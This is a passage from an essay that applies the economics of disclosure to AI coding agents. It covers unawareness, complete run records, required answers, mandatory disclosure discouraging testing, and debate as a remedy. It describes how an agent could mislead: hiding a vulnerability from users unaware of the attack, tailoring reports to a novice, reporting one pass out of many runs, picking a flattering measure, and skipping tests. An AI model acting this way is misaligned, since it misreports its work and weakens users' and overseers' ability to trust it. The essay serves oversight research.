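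Material from the agent's own notes in the failed conversation corrected 6.5% of first changes, little better than padding. The notes may not have identified what the customer needed to know, in which case showing them to customers would not have solved the problem. These experiments used old models and simulated customers, but they show why it would be a mistake to read every omission as concealment.

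### Questions the user does not know exist

The customer with the garden hose didn't know the rule existed, so had no reason to be suspicious. Economists call this unawareness. The receiver in Dye's model knows what evidence might be missing and lowers the estimate to allow for it, whereas an unaware receiver doesn't notice that anything is missing.

*Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2011) gives an example with a buyer who knows that a product may be of low or high quality but has never thought about a second feature, which makes a low-quality product worse and a high-quality one better. A seller whose high-quality product has the feature proves it, and the buyer buys more. A seller whose low-quality product has the feature says nothing about it, so the buyer takes the product for an ordinary low-quality one. Unraveling still reveals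 whether the quality is low or high, but not the bad feature.

Suppose a user who knows about a certain kind of attack values a working program at 5 if it resists the attack and at 1 if it doesn't. If this user also knows that the agent has tested for the attack, they will take a missing test result to mean that the program is vulnerable and value it at 1. A user who has never heard of the attack will still value the program at 4. An agent with a vulnerable program therefore gains 3 points by not mentioning the attack to the second user. Even proof that the agent always tests for it would not help a user who doesn't know to ask.

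Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, study a monopolist whose product may have a harmful side effect that only some customers know about. The more unaware customers there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose, because disclosure also alerts them to the side effect. If the firm can target its message more precisely, it discloses more, but only because it can do so without alerting the unaware customers. An AI system that adapts its reports to each reader could do the same by giving a security expert the test results while telling a novice only that the program works.

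Developers can also be unaware of what a model withholds. Barak and colleagues concede that a model trained to confess might give honest answers to their questions, "but not to questions we did not know to ask for". A reasoning trace might reveal a problem nobody anticipated, but only if the reader recognizes that it matters.

### Complete records

A complete record would solve the problem of selection among runs. If the user knows that a tool ledger contains every run, an agent with one pass and four failures can't appear to be a good one, because a poor agent is about 800 times as likely as a good one to produce that result.

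Receivers can't easily tell whether a record is complete. Scientists address this with preregistration, publishing their analysis plan before they see the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains why this fails for research that uses language models. Anyone can run a released model first, find the analysis that gives the desired result, and then register it as the plan. The paper proposes registering the plan for a model that doesn't exist yet. A user could apply the same idea to a coding agent by choosing new test inputs after the agent has delivered the program.

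A count of runs also leaves out other choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists many of them, including which failed responses to retry, which runs to exclude and which of several measures to report. Suppose an ineffective change to a program has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement on any one measure. An agent that can choose among twenty independent measures then has a 64% chance of finding at least one that shows an improvement.

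A legal duty to publish everything doesn't guarantee that people comply. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors had to report results to the US regulator within a year, and only 40.9% met that deadline. Software that records runs automatically should do better, but only for runs that pass through it. Even a complete record doesn't help a user who doesn't know which entry matters.

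### Required answers

A fixed list of questions for the agent to answer can make users aware of things they hadn't considered, and even an inexperienced user would notice a blank answer. For example, the agent might have to state how many times it ran the tests, which runs failed, what it changed outside the task and which security checks it skipped.

Li, Oh and colleagues tested a looser version by adding an instruction to tell customers about relevant facts, rules, options and consequences before asking them to decide. For agents that had to write private notes, the instruction raised the share of successful tasks from 52.3% to 57.6% with GPT-4o and from 59.2% to 62.6% with DeepSeek-V3.1. Without the notes, the gains were only 2.8 and 0.2 points. The instruction takes almost no effort to add and suits agents that leave things out by mistake.

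Asking an agent directly helps less when the agent gains by concealing something. An answer such as "I ran the tests once" is cheap talk unless a ledger backs it or a separate reward encourages honesty. The agent can also answer "I don't know", which brings back the problem in Dye's model, where the receiver can't tell whether the sender lacks information or is withholding it.

The list also can't include a problem that its writer has never thought of. An open question, such as the section on uncertainties in a confession, can reveal some of these problems. But training can reward a full answer only if the judge can tell when something is missing, and a judge that has never thought of the problem either can't tell that the answer omits it.

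### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

Requiring agents to disclose what they know can also give them a reason to learn less. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will test its product and disclose the result if disclosure is voluntary, but may choose not to test if disclosure is mandatory.

Suppose the coding agent, whose quality is on the scale from 1 to 5, doesn't know its quality until it runs a test, which lowers its payoff by 0.1 points. If disclosure is voluntary, the agent can't prove that it didn't test. Users expect agents to test and take silence to mean a quality of 1, so the agent does better to test and disclose, which gives it an average payoff of 2.9 points. Now suppose that the law requires agents to disclose every test result and that they always obey. Silence then proves that the agent ran no test, so users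 estimate its quality at 3. The agent now does better to skip the test, because it gets 3 points instead of 2.9, and it doesn't learn its quality.

Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reach a similar conclusion about safety. Mandatory disclosure is better for consumers given what firms already know, but firms learn more about their products' risks when they can withhold bad findings. The difference disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless.

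This suggests requiring AI agents to be tested as well as to disclose the results. Software can run the tests whenever an agent delivers a program, so the agent cannot choose to skip them. Someone other than the agent should also set the tests. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) shows that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate, and that a higher standard for passing could make the market more efficient.

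According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), workshop participants warned that companies may also have strong reasons to suppress what they know about risks in their own systems if people who report risks lack legal protection. Such protection would make it safer to disclose bad findings, and so presumably safer to look for them.

### A rival with the same evidence

The third remedy is a second sender with the opposite interest, which Milgrom and Roberts proposed in 1986 for receivers who lack the knowledge to be skeptical. It also works well against the uncertainty in Dye's model. Suppose quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, but there is now also a critic that wants the user's estimate to be low. The critic, like the agent, holds the record with probability *p*. The agent discloses any quality above the estimate that follows silence, and the critic discloses any quality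 below it. By symmetry, that estimate is ½. A good result stays hidden only if the agent lacks the record, and a bad one only if the critic lacks it, so the share of cases in which the user sees no record falls from √(1 − *p*) to 1 − *p*, or from 32% to 10% when *p* = 90%. An agent that has no record also gets a fair estimate of ½ instead of 0.24.

A critic can help even a user who is unaware of the attack. The agent with the vulnerable program has no reason to mention the attack, but a critic that knows about it gains by explaining it. The other two remedies give no one a motive to explain it.

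Debate between AI models is the closest experimental counterpart. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Software marked which quotations appeared in the story. If one model quoted selectively, the other could quote what it had left out. With debate, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, up from 60% without help, and model judges improved from 48% to 76%. Later that year, Kenton and colleagues found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that debate beat direct answering by the judge when only the debaters could read the text. Results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate thus seems most useful when the judge lacks evidence that both debaters hold.

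A critic that reads only the agent's report has little to disclose, so it needs access to the full ledger and the files. If the critic and the agent are copies of the same model, they may overlook the same flaw. The critic can also select its evidence. If it can run the program a thousand times and show only the one failure, the user needs to know about the other 999 runs. This is a reason to keep complete records of the critic's work too.
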